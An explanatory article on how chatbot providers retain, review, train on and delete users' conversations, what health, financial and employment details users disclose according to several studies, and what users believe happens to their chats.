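# Health, financial and employment details in chatbot conversations: what providers keep, how they use it, and what users are told

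## What happens to a message after it is sent to a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a large language model that is usually too big for a phone or laptop, so each message travels to servers that the provider (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini, Anthropic for Claude) owns or rents. The message usually stays on those servers after the chatbot answers. This is called *retention*, and the term also covers answers and uploaded files that the provider keeps. *Secondary use* is anything the provider does with the conversation beyond answering, such as training later models on it, using it to select advertisements or studying it for research.

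People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels at work because a useful answer often depends on those details. What happens to these details varies with the provider, the account type and a few settings, and outsiders know about it mostly from what providers publish. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of five consumer chatbots (the three above, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek) as of February 2026. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, did not audit the companies' systems, so the comparison shows what providers reserve the right to do with a conversation but not how often they do it.

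### A request for medical leave

Suppose a user types the following. The user and the firm are both invented.

> Please help me write to HR at Calderbrook Freight asking for eight weeks' medical leave from 1 March. I've just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis and I start treatment next month. Don't make it sound as if I'm leaving. I've missed two mortgage payments and I can't lose this job.

In the message, the user states a diagnosis, the start of treatment, an employer, the dates of an absence and arrears on a home loan. A reader could also work out that her savings are probably low, that HR may not know about the illness yet, that she may need more time off in later years, and that her household may depend on her wage. Working out something that a user did not state is called *inference*. Some of these guesses could be wrong (she may have a partner who earns well), and a wrong guess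 can hurt her as much as a right one if a lender has it.

Her diagnosis is also *sensitive data*, the term for kinds of personal information that many privacy laws give extra protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes health in this category but not debts, so of the two most damaging facts in her message, only the diagnosis gets that protection.

If she had used a search engine, she might have typed "medical leave letter template" and disclosed only a topic. Christakis treats chatbots separately from search mainly because a chat tends to connect the topic to the user's family, bank balance and state of mind in one narrative.

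Providers collect other information along with the text of a message. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, along with the internet address, the time of the request, the type of device and its general location. The longer list in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* includes summaries of chats, the model's intermediate "thinking" steps and, where the user has stored them, home and work addresses. A message that never mentions the user's name can therefore be stored in an account that includes it.

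OpenAI also states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. This commitment would not bind anyone else who obtained the text. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, treat inference as a separate class of privacy incident, in which someone uses a language model to deduce a person's age, location or other attributes from available information. Of the 1,322 research papers on AI and privacy they counted, less than 8% focused on this class or two others (leaks through AI agents, and the gathering of scattered public facts about a person).

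### From the keyboard to the history

When the user presses send, the message goes to the provider's servers, where the model processes it along with the earlier conversation and generates a draft letter. Some of these servers may belong to other companies. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere.

The exchange then appears in the user's history. A regular ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and archiving it does not change how long the company keeps it. Gemini deletes saved activity automatically after a period that the user can change.

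Automated safety systems examine conversations too. According to Christakis, Anthropic runs specially trained versions of Claude that monitor conversations as they happen and can pass some to a person. If the system flags a conversation as a breach of the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for longer than usual and the system's numerical score for even longer. An ordinary letter about sick leave is unlikely to be flagged, but the example shows that a provider may hold records about a conversation as well as the conversation itself.

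A message may also be copied so that it isn't lost if a machine fails. Google explains in its documentation for cloud customers that it can replicate data in several data centres at once, and that it divides storage into active and backup systems. Those pages cover business customers' files rather than Gemini chats, but any large online service has the same reason to duplicate its data.

Users can open a *temporary chat*, which some providers call incognito, to keep a conversation out of their history and out of training. The provider usually still stores it for a short time (72 hours at Google, up to 30 days at OpenAI). Google does this so that the model can use the recent part of the chat as context for its next reply, and so that a copy exists if a system fails. It also stores temporary chats for safety, and its human reviewers may still see them for that purpose. If a user saves a temporary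 chat at OpenAI, it is then treated like any regular chat.

### Memory, reviewers and training sets

Chatbots can keep copies of some information apart from the conversation. A chatbot with a memory feature may store the diagnosis as a separate note for use in later chats. If the user uploads her neurologist's letter, ChatGPT can save the file in a library outside the conversation.

The provider's staff or contractors may also read the exchange for quality, safety or support, which is called *human review*. OpenAI lists four reasons for it: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to trained reviewers, who judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones. It disconnects the chats from the user's account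 before outside contractors receive them. Both companies warn users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

Disconnecting a chat from an account is a form of *de-identification*, the removal of names and other direct identifiers. This protects the user from a reviewer who has never heard of her, but it would do little if the reviewer had a cousin at Calderbrook Freight, because the text still includes her employer, her illness and the date of her leave. Christakis makes the same objection in general terms and adds that users typically cannot find out whether a reviewer has seen a particular conversation.

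The message may also be used to train later models. All five services that Christakis examined have an *opt-out default* for consumers, meaning that the provider may train on their conversations unless they turn the setting off. Even after a user opts out, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer from OpenAI's or xAI's chatbot can make the whole conversation available for training. A user who rates her draft letter may therefore also make the diagnosis she mentioned in that conversation available.

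A model trained on the letter could repeat it to a stranger, but Christakis finds few documented cases in which a mainstream chatbot has repeated identifiable private chats. Providers train models in periodic runs, so the next user will not see the letter. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its data before training. Models do memorise some text. Christakis reports a February 2026 study in which researchers at Stanford and Yale induced Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. Those researchers could prompt the model with published sentences, however, and an outsider looking for one woman's letter would not know how it began. Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have worried too much about memorisation compared with other dangers. One of these is exposure of the transcript, without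 the model's direct involvement, through a breach, a legal proceeding or a consent that the user did not understand.

### What deleting a chat removes

Deletion happens in stages. Google first removes a deleted item from the user's view, then clears it from its storage systems. Clearing may involve repeated passes and a recovery period in case the user deleted the item by mistake. Encrypted backups can hold the data for some months longer. OpenAI and Anthropic also remove a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and schedule its removal from their back-end systems for later.

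Some copies remain after those delays end because the provider stores them separately from the chat. Deleting a chat does not delete a file that ChatGPT saved separately. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove a saved memory must delete both the memory and the chat it came from. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have seen, even when users delete their activity. Users cannot access or delete these copies because Google has already disconnected the chats from users' accounts.

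Deleting a chat may not remove it from training data. OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats, except those it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic commits to keeping a deleted chat out of future training, but *How long do you store my data?* states that the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. All three companies also make exceptions for security and legal duties. An empty history therefore means only that the user can no longer see the conversation, though most people would take it to mean more.

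### Consumer, workplace and developer accounts

Everything so far concerns consumer plans, the free and paid accounts that individuals open for themselves. Christakis found that training was switched on by default for the paid consumer tiers of ChatGPT and Claude as well as the free ones.

OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default, though an organisation can choose to share it. However, OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, a notice for people whose employer or school runs their account, warns that the administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain or delete the data in it. For the letter to Calderbrook Freight, this access matters more than training. The user intends to tell HR about her leave in her own words, but if she drafts the letter in an account that her employer manages, the employer may also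 be able to read the sentence about the mortgage. Even if she uses a personal account, OpenAI may inform her employer that somebody has opened an account with one of its email addresses.

Other companies' software can send messages to a chatbot's underlying model through an application programming interface (API). People often use an API without knowing it, for example in a budgeting app or a benefits portal. OpenAI's contracts with these companies, not its consumer privacy policy, cover the content it processes for them. The app's maker may also keep a copy of the user's messages under its own policy.

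Some of these customers negotiate *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after it has served the request. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists such an agreement as one exception to the standard deletion schedule for its API. OpenAI tells developers that under zero data retention it keeps customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, but that certain features may still store data.

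### The kinds of harm

Storing a message makes harm possible but does not prove that any has occurred. Most of the harms people fear require someone else to obtain the text, or a conclusion drawn from it, and then act on it.

Embarrassment is the easiest harm to cause. A relative can cause it by reading the chat history on an unlocked laptop, even if the provider has done nothing wrong.

Discrimination requires someone with power over the user, such as a manager who might pass her over for promotion after learning of her multiple sclerosis, or an insurer who might charge her more or refuse cover. Fraud depends on details that make an impersonation convincing. A caller who knows that she has missed two payments can pose as her mortgage lender, and one who knows her employer can pose as its payroll office. Mireshghallah and Li note that more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login credentials have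 appeared on dark-web markets. These credentials could give buyers access to users' chat histories, but the figure does not count the frauds that followed.

A conversation can become evidence in a lawsuit. If Calderbrook Freight dismissed the user and she sued, its lawyers might ask for her chats and compare what she told the chatbot about her health with what she told the company. Deleting the chats may not prevent this, because a court can order a provider to keep chats that users have deleted, as a US federal court ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

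Self-censorship, unlike all of these, can happen even if nobody sees the message. Christakis argues that people who cannot tell how confidential a chatbot is will sometimes say too much and sometimes withhold details the answer depends on. The user could leave out her employer's name and the mortgage and still get a good letter. But if she then asked how treatment might affect her work and was too worried to name the illness, she would get only general advice about sick leave.

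## What people disclose: studies of chatbot conversations

Providers hold the fullest record of what people tell chatbots but publish only summaries, so outside researchers have had to find conversations elsewhere. Some have studied chats from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access, some have paid users for their ChatGPT histories, and others have collected chats that users made public through a link. These sources cover different people, and each research team counts differently, so the figures for health, money and work vary a good deal.

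### An early count

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) draws on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators had offered free access to the models on a public website to anyone who agreed to share their chats. The researchers took no more than one conversation from each internet address so that a few heavy users could not dominate the sample.

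The researchers used commercial software to look for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses and account numbers. They then used GPT-4 to label each conversation by task, such as translation or code editing, and by sensitive topic, such as healthcare, finances or job applications. They checked 20 conversations for each label by hand and dropped the labels that were wrong too often. The topic labels they kept were right 87% of the time on average.

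The software found PII in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's curators had already removed some. That figure overstates how many users identified themselves. Most of the PII was names of people and organisations, and since many users were writing stories, some of those people were probably fictional. The software also mislabelled some text, including every string it identified as an international bank account number. Most of these were access codes for online services.

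Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic that a search for PII would not catch, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Healthcare came up in 4.1% of conversations. But people can raise these topics without disclosing anything about themselves. One healthcare example is a question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia, which somebody could ask for an essay.

These percentages are now mainly of historical interest. WildChat's users chatted through a research website that required no account. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some chose it to hide what they were doing, such as writing erotica or trying to break the models' rules. People who wanted help with a letter to a doctor had less reason to use the site.

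### Health details in donated ChatGPT histories

The most detailed figures on health come from *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a study of ordinary ChatGPT accounts. The participants were people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who do small online tasks for pay on Clickworker. Each participant exported their full ChatGPT history, uploaded it to the researchers and answered a short survey about age, gender and country. Software then removed names and email addresses from the account data and replaced names, places and phone numbers in the messages with placeholders.

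Zaman and Hoque excluded people who had written ten messages or fewer, which left 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users. WildChat's users knew in advance that others might read their chats, whereas the Clickworker participants had written most of theirs, over up to three years, before anyone asked for them.

The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta that they could run without sending the chats to another company, to analyze the user's side of each conversation. The model placed any health disclosure in one of seven categories, using the riskiest if several applied, and scored the conversation's privacy risk from 1 (no personal health data) to 5 (extreme risk).

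| Category | What it covers | Share of health disclosures | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic context | Age, gender or occupation, given to explain a health question | About 40% | 2 |
| Lifestyle and wellness | Diet, exercise, sleep, supplements | About 25% | 2 |
| Symptoms and physical state | Pain, rashes, blood pressure and similar | 16% | 3 |
| Healthcare navigation | Names of local hospitals, clinics or doctors | 9% | 4 |
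| Stigmatised conditions | Mental or reproductive health, HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, substance use | 8% | 5 |
| Direct clinical identifiers | Medical record numbers, biometric data, a full name linked to a condition | Under 2% | 5 |
| Environmental and social conditions | Illness linked to housing, water, food or local hazards | Under 1% | 3 |

Llama classified 21.31% of the conversations as containing personal health information. About two-thirds of these fell into the two mildest categories, so a typical case is someone who gives their age before asking about a diet or describes a workout. Of all conversations, 3.27% scored 3, and 3.62%, or 6,532 conversations, scored 4 or 5.

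The score adds little to the category, because Zaman and Hoque's instructions tied each category to a number. "High or extreme risk" therefore means that a user named a hospital or doctor, gave a record number or full name, or mentioned a condition from the stigmatised list. A user who asks about a named clinic's opening hours could score 4, while one who describes chest pain at length would score 3. The letter to Calderbrook Freight fits the scheme badly, because multiple sclerosis is not on the stigmatised list and the user is not describing symptoms to get a diagnosis. The danger for her is that a particular employer finds out, and the scale does not measure that.

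Women disclosed health details in 27% of their conversations and men in 18%. The rate by country was 33% in Brazil and 18% to 19% in the other three. Zaman and Hoque suggest that Brazilians turn to ChatGPT because of long waits for public healthcare, but the samples also differ. The Brazilian participants were the oldest group and the only one with more women than men, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which describes the same donated histories.

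### Testing the 21% figure

One of the instructions to Llama probably pushed the figure up. The model had to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. A woman who asked about her father's tablets without mentioning him would therefore be counted as disclosing her own illness. The same could happen to a nursing student revising drug doses, and the sample included many students. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed about a fifth of the conversations as coursework. Zaman and Hoque also instructed the model to treat purely educational questions as harmless, but the conversations often didn't show who was asking.

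Removing names probably lowered the high-risk figure. Two of the categories depend on names, and the software had replaced names and places before Llama processed the text. Llama could count a named hospital only if the software had missed the name or the surrounding words showed what the placeholder stood for. OpenAI had received the original messages with the names in them.

Zaman and Hoque checked 200 of Llama's decisions themselves and judged 94% of them correct. This is weaker support than it looks, because they reviewed labels and reasons that Llama had already supplied instead of labelling the conversations blind. They also judged them by the same rules, so the check could not show whether the rule about symptoms was a good one. Because they spread the sample across the health categories, it provides little evidence about disclosures that Llama missed.

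Some of the reported figures don't add up. The shares of conversations with and without health details total slightly more than 100%, and the counts for scores 2 to 5 come to 37,828 conversations, or 21.1%. That difference is trivial, but there is a larger one in the sample. The original donation contained 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, and 23,533 of those conversations are missing. The 195 people excluded for writing ten messages or fewer could account for at most 1,950 of them, so some other step must have removed the rest.

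Comparing the result with other analyses of the same histories is a better test. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to group the conversations by subject without choosing the subjects in advance. Health and wellness made up 10.1% of Indian conversations and 17.3% of Brazilian ones, roughly half the rates of health disclosure measured with Llama in those countries. The gap probably arises partly because people often mention their health while discussing something else, as the user does in her letter about leave, and partly because Llama's rule was too broad.

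Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analyzed individual messages from the same donors. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. Among those, 3.9% were about physical health and 1.4% about mental health, together just under one in fifty of all messages. This is much lower than one conversation in five, partly because conversations averaged about six messages and one health message was enough for a conversation to count. Each message also received only one label, and messages about diet and exercise were probably mostly labeled "lifestyle and habits" instead of health.

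The participants came from Clickworker, which limits how well these figures apply to other people. They were mostly under 35, did paid work online and were willing to sell researchers their chat histories. People with the most to hide may have declined to take part or deleted some chats first. On the other hand, people who find it hard to see a doctor may ask chatbots about their health more often than others do. The figures are therefore a poor guide to office workers in Germany, for example. Even so, if half of the conversations that scored 4 or 5 were scored wrongly, more than 3,000 would remain, from about a thousand people.

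### What a model can work out from a conversation

Counting what users disclose leaves out what a model can infer about them. To measure inference, researchers need to check the model's guesses against facts about each user, which they seldom have for real chats. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* by generating conversations from known facts.

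The researchers began with 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Each profile covered 21 attributes, including severity of depression, counselling, medication, age, education, occupation and income relative to the poverty line. Anthropic's Claude then played the person in a chat about their mental health. It was told to write briefly and casually, treat personal information as private and deflect questions that seemed too sensitive. A licensed psychotherapist on the team reviewed these instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played a general-purpose chatbot and did not see the profile. The simulated user sent an average of about 12 messages per conversation.

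GPT-5.4 then read each finished transcript, again without the profile, and gave up to three ranked guesses for each attribute it found evidence about. Each conversation's score was the percentage of the 21 attributes that the model guessed correctly. The average was 33%, or about seven attributes, when only the first guess counted, and 41%, or between eight and nine, when any of the three could count. Scores for individual conversations ranged from 5% to 71%.

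In the most revealing conversation, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes. They described a married woman of 43 who worked in a hospital, lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had stopped counselling within the past year. Her colleagues could probably recognise her from that description.

The higher average is lenient because it allows three guesses. One attribute, the level of distress, has only three possible values, so the guesses are bound to include the right one. Both averages also count facts that the simulated user stated outright, such as her marital status if she wrote "my husband". The share that the model worked out from indirect clues must therefore be smaller than 33–41%.

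Conversations about mood apparently revealed much more about people's jobs than about their incomes. GPT-5.4 found evidence about occupation in 108 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 65% of those 108. It guessed income in only eight conversations, and its first guess was right in three.

Using synthetic users let the researchers know the right answers, vary one factor at a time and avoid exposing anyone's secrets. They found, for example, that the severity of distress made almost no difference to how much the model recovered. But synthetic users cannot show how often real people confide such things. Claude's writing may also contain clues that another language model can detect more easily than those in human writing.

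To see how realistic the synthetic conversations were, Wang and colleagues compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but the attributes differed. The severity of depression came up in 86% of the synthetic conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex came up in 25% of the synthetic conversations and 86% of the real ones. Claude talked mostly about symptoms, probably because it had been told to play someone in distress, whereas real people mentioned their age, sex and education in passing. The real sessions were with counsellors, and people may talk differently to a chatbot.

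Zaman and Garimella's donated histories allow a check with real users, though for fewer attributes. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked Llama to guess each user's age group, gender and country from the rest. They scored its guesses using F1, which penalises both missed cases and false ones and is 1 for a perfect result. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

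Many of the errors followed stereotypes. Llama misidentified about half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed no one aged 45 or over in the right age group. For the 212 Indian participants who also donated their Google search histories, Llama guessed income slightly better from the searches (0.62) than from the chats (0.56).

### Financial and employment details

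The evidence on money and work is more limited than the evidence on health. Researchers have mostly treated each as one broad category among many, without a scale of severity like Zaman and Hoque's.

In Zaman and Garimella's study, 5.9% of the messages with personal information concerned wealth or salary. That is about 2% of all messages, or some 25,000, and slightly more than physical and mental health combined. "Job and education" was the largest category, with 25.1% of the messages with personal information and nearly 9% of all messages. It includes students who mention their course as well as employees who name their firm, so the figure doesn't measure how many people disclosed something an employer could use against them. None of the study's 20 categories is specifically for debts, tax forms, bank statements, payslips, workplace disputes or dismissals.

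Financial details may be more common than this count suggests. Zaman and Garimella used a filter to select messages for labelling, and its instructions gave "How do I pay my loan?" as an example of a message to leave out. Some questions that implied a debt may therefore not have been counted in the wealth category. The labelling instructions, however, tended to raise the count, because they told the model to assume that whatever a user asked about concerned the user.

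*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) examined 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. It found private data in 8% of them. Financial data made up 4% of this private data and health data 3%, so each appeared in only a few of every thousand shared chats. The financial category consists of card numbers, bank accounts, tax identifiers, cryptocurrency wallets and transactions, so it might not include a user who wrote about missed mortgage payments without giving an account number. Users had also chosen to share these chats, and most would presumably hesitate to share one containing their bank details.

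Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that "finance and earning" accounted for 17.7% of Indian conversations, 11.6% of Brazilian ones and 3.3% of Nigerian ones. These figures may overstate financial disclosure because the theme includes ways of making money online, a natural interest for people who do paid tasks on the internet. Someone who asks how to earn from a YouTube channel, for example, discloses little about their finances.

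Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that about a fifth of conversations concerned work, and that recurring tasks included CVs, job applications, interview preparation and professional emails. A CV puts a name, contact details, employers and dates on one page. But they warn that gig workers and students write more CVs and applications than office workers do. Their sample probably also contains fewer payslips, grievances and dismissals than a sample of salaried employees would. Users may also upload payslips or bank statements as files, which studies that count typed text would probably miss.

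### Why routine tasks draw out personal details

Chatbots sometimes need personal details to answer a request. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 400 conversations in which users mainly expressed feelings or reflections, and found that nearly all also contained a request. The details users disclosed made the answers specific. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another, in Nigeria, asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying.

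A model usually doesn't need real personal details to edit or translate a text. It can correct the grammar of a sentence about a salary of £31,000 just as well if the figure is changed to £10,000. Yet in *Trust No Bot*, software that detects personal information found a name or other identifier in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Users also pasted in private emails and text messages, especially about work and money. One business email included the name of a man who had agreed to a lower price, along with the old and new figures. In another conversation, a draft recommendation letter included a student's courses and marks.

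These details are in the text because its eventual reader needs them, as when an admissions office needs a student's marks or a payroll department needs an employee's salary. The chatbot receives them because the user pastes in the whole document, which takes a few seconds. To hide them, the user would have to replace each name and figure with a stand-in and restore the originals afterwards. For a short email, this could take longer than correcting the email by hand.

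Pasted documents often contain other people's details. The student and the man who agreed to the lower price had no say in whether a chatbot company received information about them, and they may never find out that it did.

People can disclose more as a conversation continues. In the longer shared chats that Mollaeefar and colleagues examined, 60% of the private data appeared in the last quarter of the conversation. They suggest that users may become less careful as they go on. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot's first draft is too general, so the user adds details. Length itself may matter less than this finding suggests, since Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of messages and the number of attributes a model could guess.

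People's use of chatbots also changes over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each participant's first three active months on ChatGPT with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of participants. If people confide more as they get used to a chatbot, samples from its early years, such as WildChat, will tend to understate how much users confide now.

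## What users believe happens to their conversations

Studies of real conversations show what people disclose, but not what they think happens to it. Researchers have asked users about this, mostly in Britain and the United States, and many of the answers conflict with what providers state in their documents.

### Awareness of training

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They then surveyed those who used a chatbot at least once a week and kept 906 responses. Of these users, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, 35.8% knew, and 10.5% did not believe that companies did so. Most (76.5%) were unsure whether they could opt out.

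In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least monthly and got a very different result. They found that 75.8% had already heard of companies training on chats. Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and about 70% of each sample had a degree, so education probably doesn't explain the gap.

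The survey's wording may explain some of it. Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start because some people who tried an early version did not know the term. They then asked whether participants had already heard of a company using someone's chat history to "train and improve" its models. They suspect many people pictured ordinary product improvement, not a model that might memorise their words. Knowledge of the opt-out was low in this survey too. Only 28.9% knew it existed, and 7.1% had used it.

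The most recent national figures come from DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of 1,944 US adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of the six facts the survey listed about how companies store, review and disclose chats.

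DuckDuckGo promotes its own chatbot service as private, so it benefits if people worry about rival services. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026), the company used an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region and did not weight the results. The sample included people who don't use chatbots and have less reason to know how they work, but about a third of self-described active users also knew none of the six facts. Some respondents may have claimed to know a fact because the question had just stated it, so actual knowledge may be lower than reported.

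### A misattributed figure

*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of privacy risks. People sometimes attribute this figure to Malki and colleagues, perhaps because two of their percentages are close to it: 75.8% had heard of chats being used for training, and 76.4% expected a deleted history to disappear permanently at once. Neither percentage measures a lack of basic understanding, and the first is closer to a measure of awareness.

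The 76% figure is weak evidence even when correctly attributed. Ive and colleagues had 41 participants, mostly university computer science students and staff, and they give the figure in their summary without explaining how they reached it. The most likely match in their tables is the 76% of participants who took no more than one measure to protect their privacy when using chatbots. If that is the source, the figure describes what participants did, not what they understood.

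The same summary gives 27% as the share who did not understand how providers handle data. In the body of the paper, however, the same figure is the share who mentioned that chatbots store and use data, though most of them were vague about how.

### Deletion and opting out

In *Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions*, published before ChatGPT was released, Belen Saglam, Nurse and Hodges (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 491 British citizens and found that their concerns centred on the deletion and misuse of personal information.

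Malki and colleagues tested what users now expect a delete button to do. They showed participants an unbranded settings page and asked when certain things would happen after someone pressed "Delete all chats". Participants chose from six answers ranging from "immediately" to "never".

| Expected result of deleting all chats | Immediately | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can no longer open the chat history | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
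| The company permanently deletes the chat history | 76.4% | 18.4% | 5.2% |
| The model loses the patterns it learned from the chats | 31.8% | 20.8% | 47.4% |

Most participants correctly believed that they lose access to a chat when they delete it, but they also thought it was permanently deleted right away. OpenAI, for example, normally completes permanent deletion within 30 days. Participants probably didn't just mean that the chat disappears from the list on the screen, because the survey asked about that separately. For most chats, they are wrong by only a matter of weeks, but the mistake matters more when an exception applies, such as Google's practice of keeping chats that its reviewers have seen. People who believe that deletion is immediate have no reason to ask about such exceptions.

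Participants were more divided about what happens to a trained model. About 43% expected information from their chats to disappear from the model immediately or within days. No provider offers this, because removing specific information from a large trained model remains difficult. Malki and colleagues mention earlier interviews in which people assumed that ChatGPT worked like a search engine. Someone who believed this would have no reason to think that a model could keep anything after the company had deleted the original text.

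The same mistake appeared when participants chose the most likely effect of opting out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned, and 10% expected the company to keep training on their data anyway. A user who has discussed her illness for a year and then opts out may therefore believe she has removed those conversations from models already trained on them.

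### Threads, paid plans and medical confidentiality

Users may also believe that no one else sees a chat and that the chatbot does not use it outside that thread, though the evidence for this is more limited. In Malki and colleagues' survey, only 39.8% of respondents had heard of company staff reading chats, although 91% considered it possible after reading the scenario.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten US computer science students using an imitation of ChatGPT, two of whom turned off its memory feature. One wondered whether the chatbot would also forget earlier messages in the same conversation, and the other evidently did not expect it to. The imitation did forget them, but the real ChatGPT setting does not work that way, so the study itself caused some of the confusion. Still, the students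 could not tell from the setting's name which messages it covered, and people with less technical knowledge probably find this harder.

A subscriber might assume that a paid plan guarantees privacy, but none of these surveys measured how many people believe this. One of the six "facts" in DuckDuckGo's survey was that free accounts often have weaker privacy protections than paid ones. That fairly describes the difference between a free account and a business workspace, but paying for a consumer plan with ChatGPT or Claude does not switch off training. A subscriber who thought it did could still have answered that they knew this fact.

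Users could come to harm if they believe that a health conversation with a chatbot is confidential, as it would be with a doctor. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave an interview, and smaller groups kept a diary for four weeks, joined focus groups or returned for a final interview. The researchers found that participants expected more privacy than the law gave them. A licensed therapist has professional duties to a client that the provider of a general-purpose chatbot does not.

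How people started using chatbots may help explain these expectations. Most participants began with work, study or looking things up, and only gradually came to discuss their relationships and distress. They therefore had no equivalent of a first therapy appointment, where the therapist would explain what is confidential. Several also valued being able to talk without being judged, which would be easy to mistake for talking in private.

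DuckDuckGo found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. They did not necessarily think the chatbot was confidential. Someone may hide a drinking problem from their doctor because the doctor knows them, but care much less whether a stranger at a technology company reads about it.

### The privacy paradox

The *privacy paradox* is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) and found a "stark disconnect" between the users' concerns and their behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether such users are content to trade privacy for the service or unable to judge the trade.

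Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). They get this help immediately, whereas any harm from sharing personal details is uncertain, so a sensible person could be content with the exchange. Researchers call this weighing of benefits against risks the *privacy calculus*.

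Users also seem more willing to share some kinds of information than others. Malki and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of data with a chatbot if it were relevant to their task. While 93.4% were not at all willing to share banking details, only 28.4% said the same of their budget and purchases, and 20.9% of their health and medical history. Almost three-quarters were at most slightly concerned about their conversations being used for training, and about three-quarters of those who knew they could opt out had not done so.

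An older US survey found a similar tolerance among people who used chatbots for health. For Consumer Reports' *A.I. Chatbots* (2024), NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,070 adults in November 2023. NORC told them that companies could collect health information from chats and asked which uses of it were "acceptable". Overall, 45% said companies should never store it. Among people who had used a chatbot for health in the past six months, 28% said this, compared with 50% of those who had not. Training on the information was acceptable to 41% of these health users and 26% of everyone else. Health users do seem more relaxed, perhaps because people who objected stayed away from chatbots, but most still did not find training acceptable.

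People cannot weigh a risk they have never heard of. Participants in Malki and colleagues' study knew most about the use of chats for training and worried least about it. They worried far more about some practices that few of them had considered. In one scenario, a company analysed a user's chats about budgeting and sold predictions to credit agencies, which lowered the user's credit score. Only 19.9% had heard of this possibility, but about 59% were quite or very concerned after reading about it. The scenario was hypothetical, and a frightening story may produce more concern in a survey than in daily life. But if most users had never thought of this risk, they had not accepted it when they asked for help with a budget.

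Users can withhold an account number, but they have little way of knowing what a model could infer from months of ordinary questions, which makes it harder to decide what to share. Some participants raised this problem themselves. Others had given up, including one who felt that people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". In a survey of behaviour, people who take no precautions because they seem useless may look the same as people who don't care.

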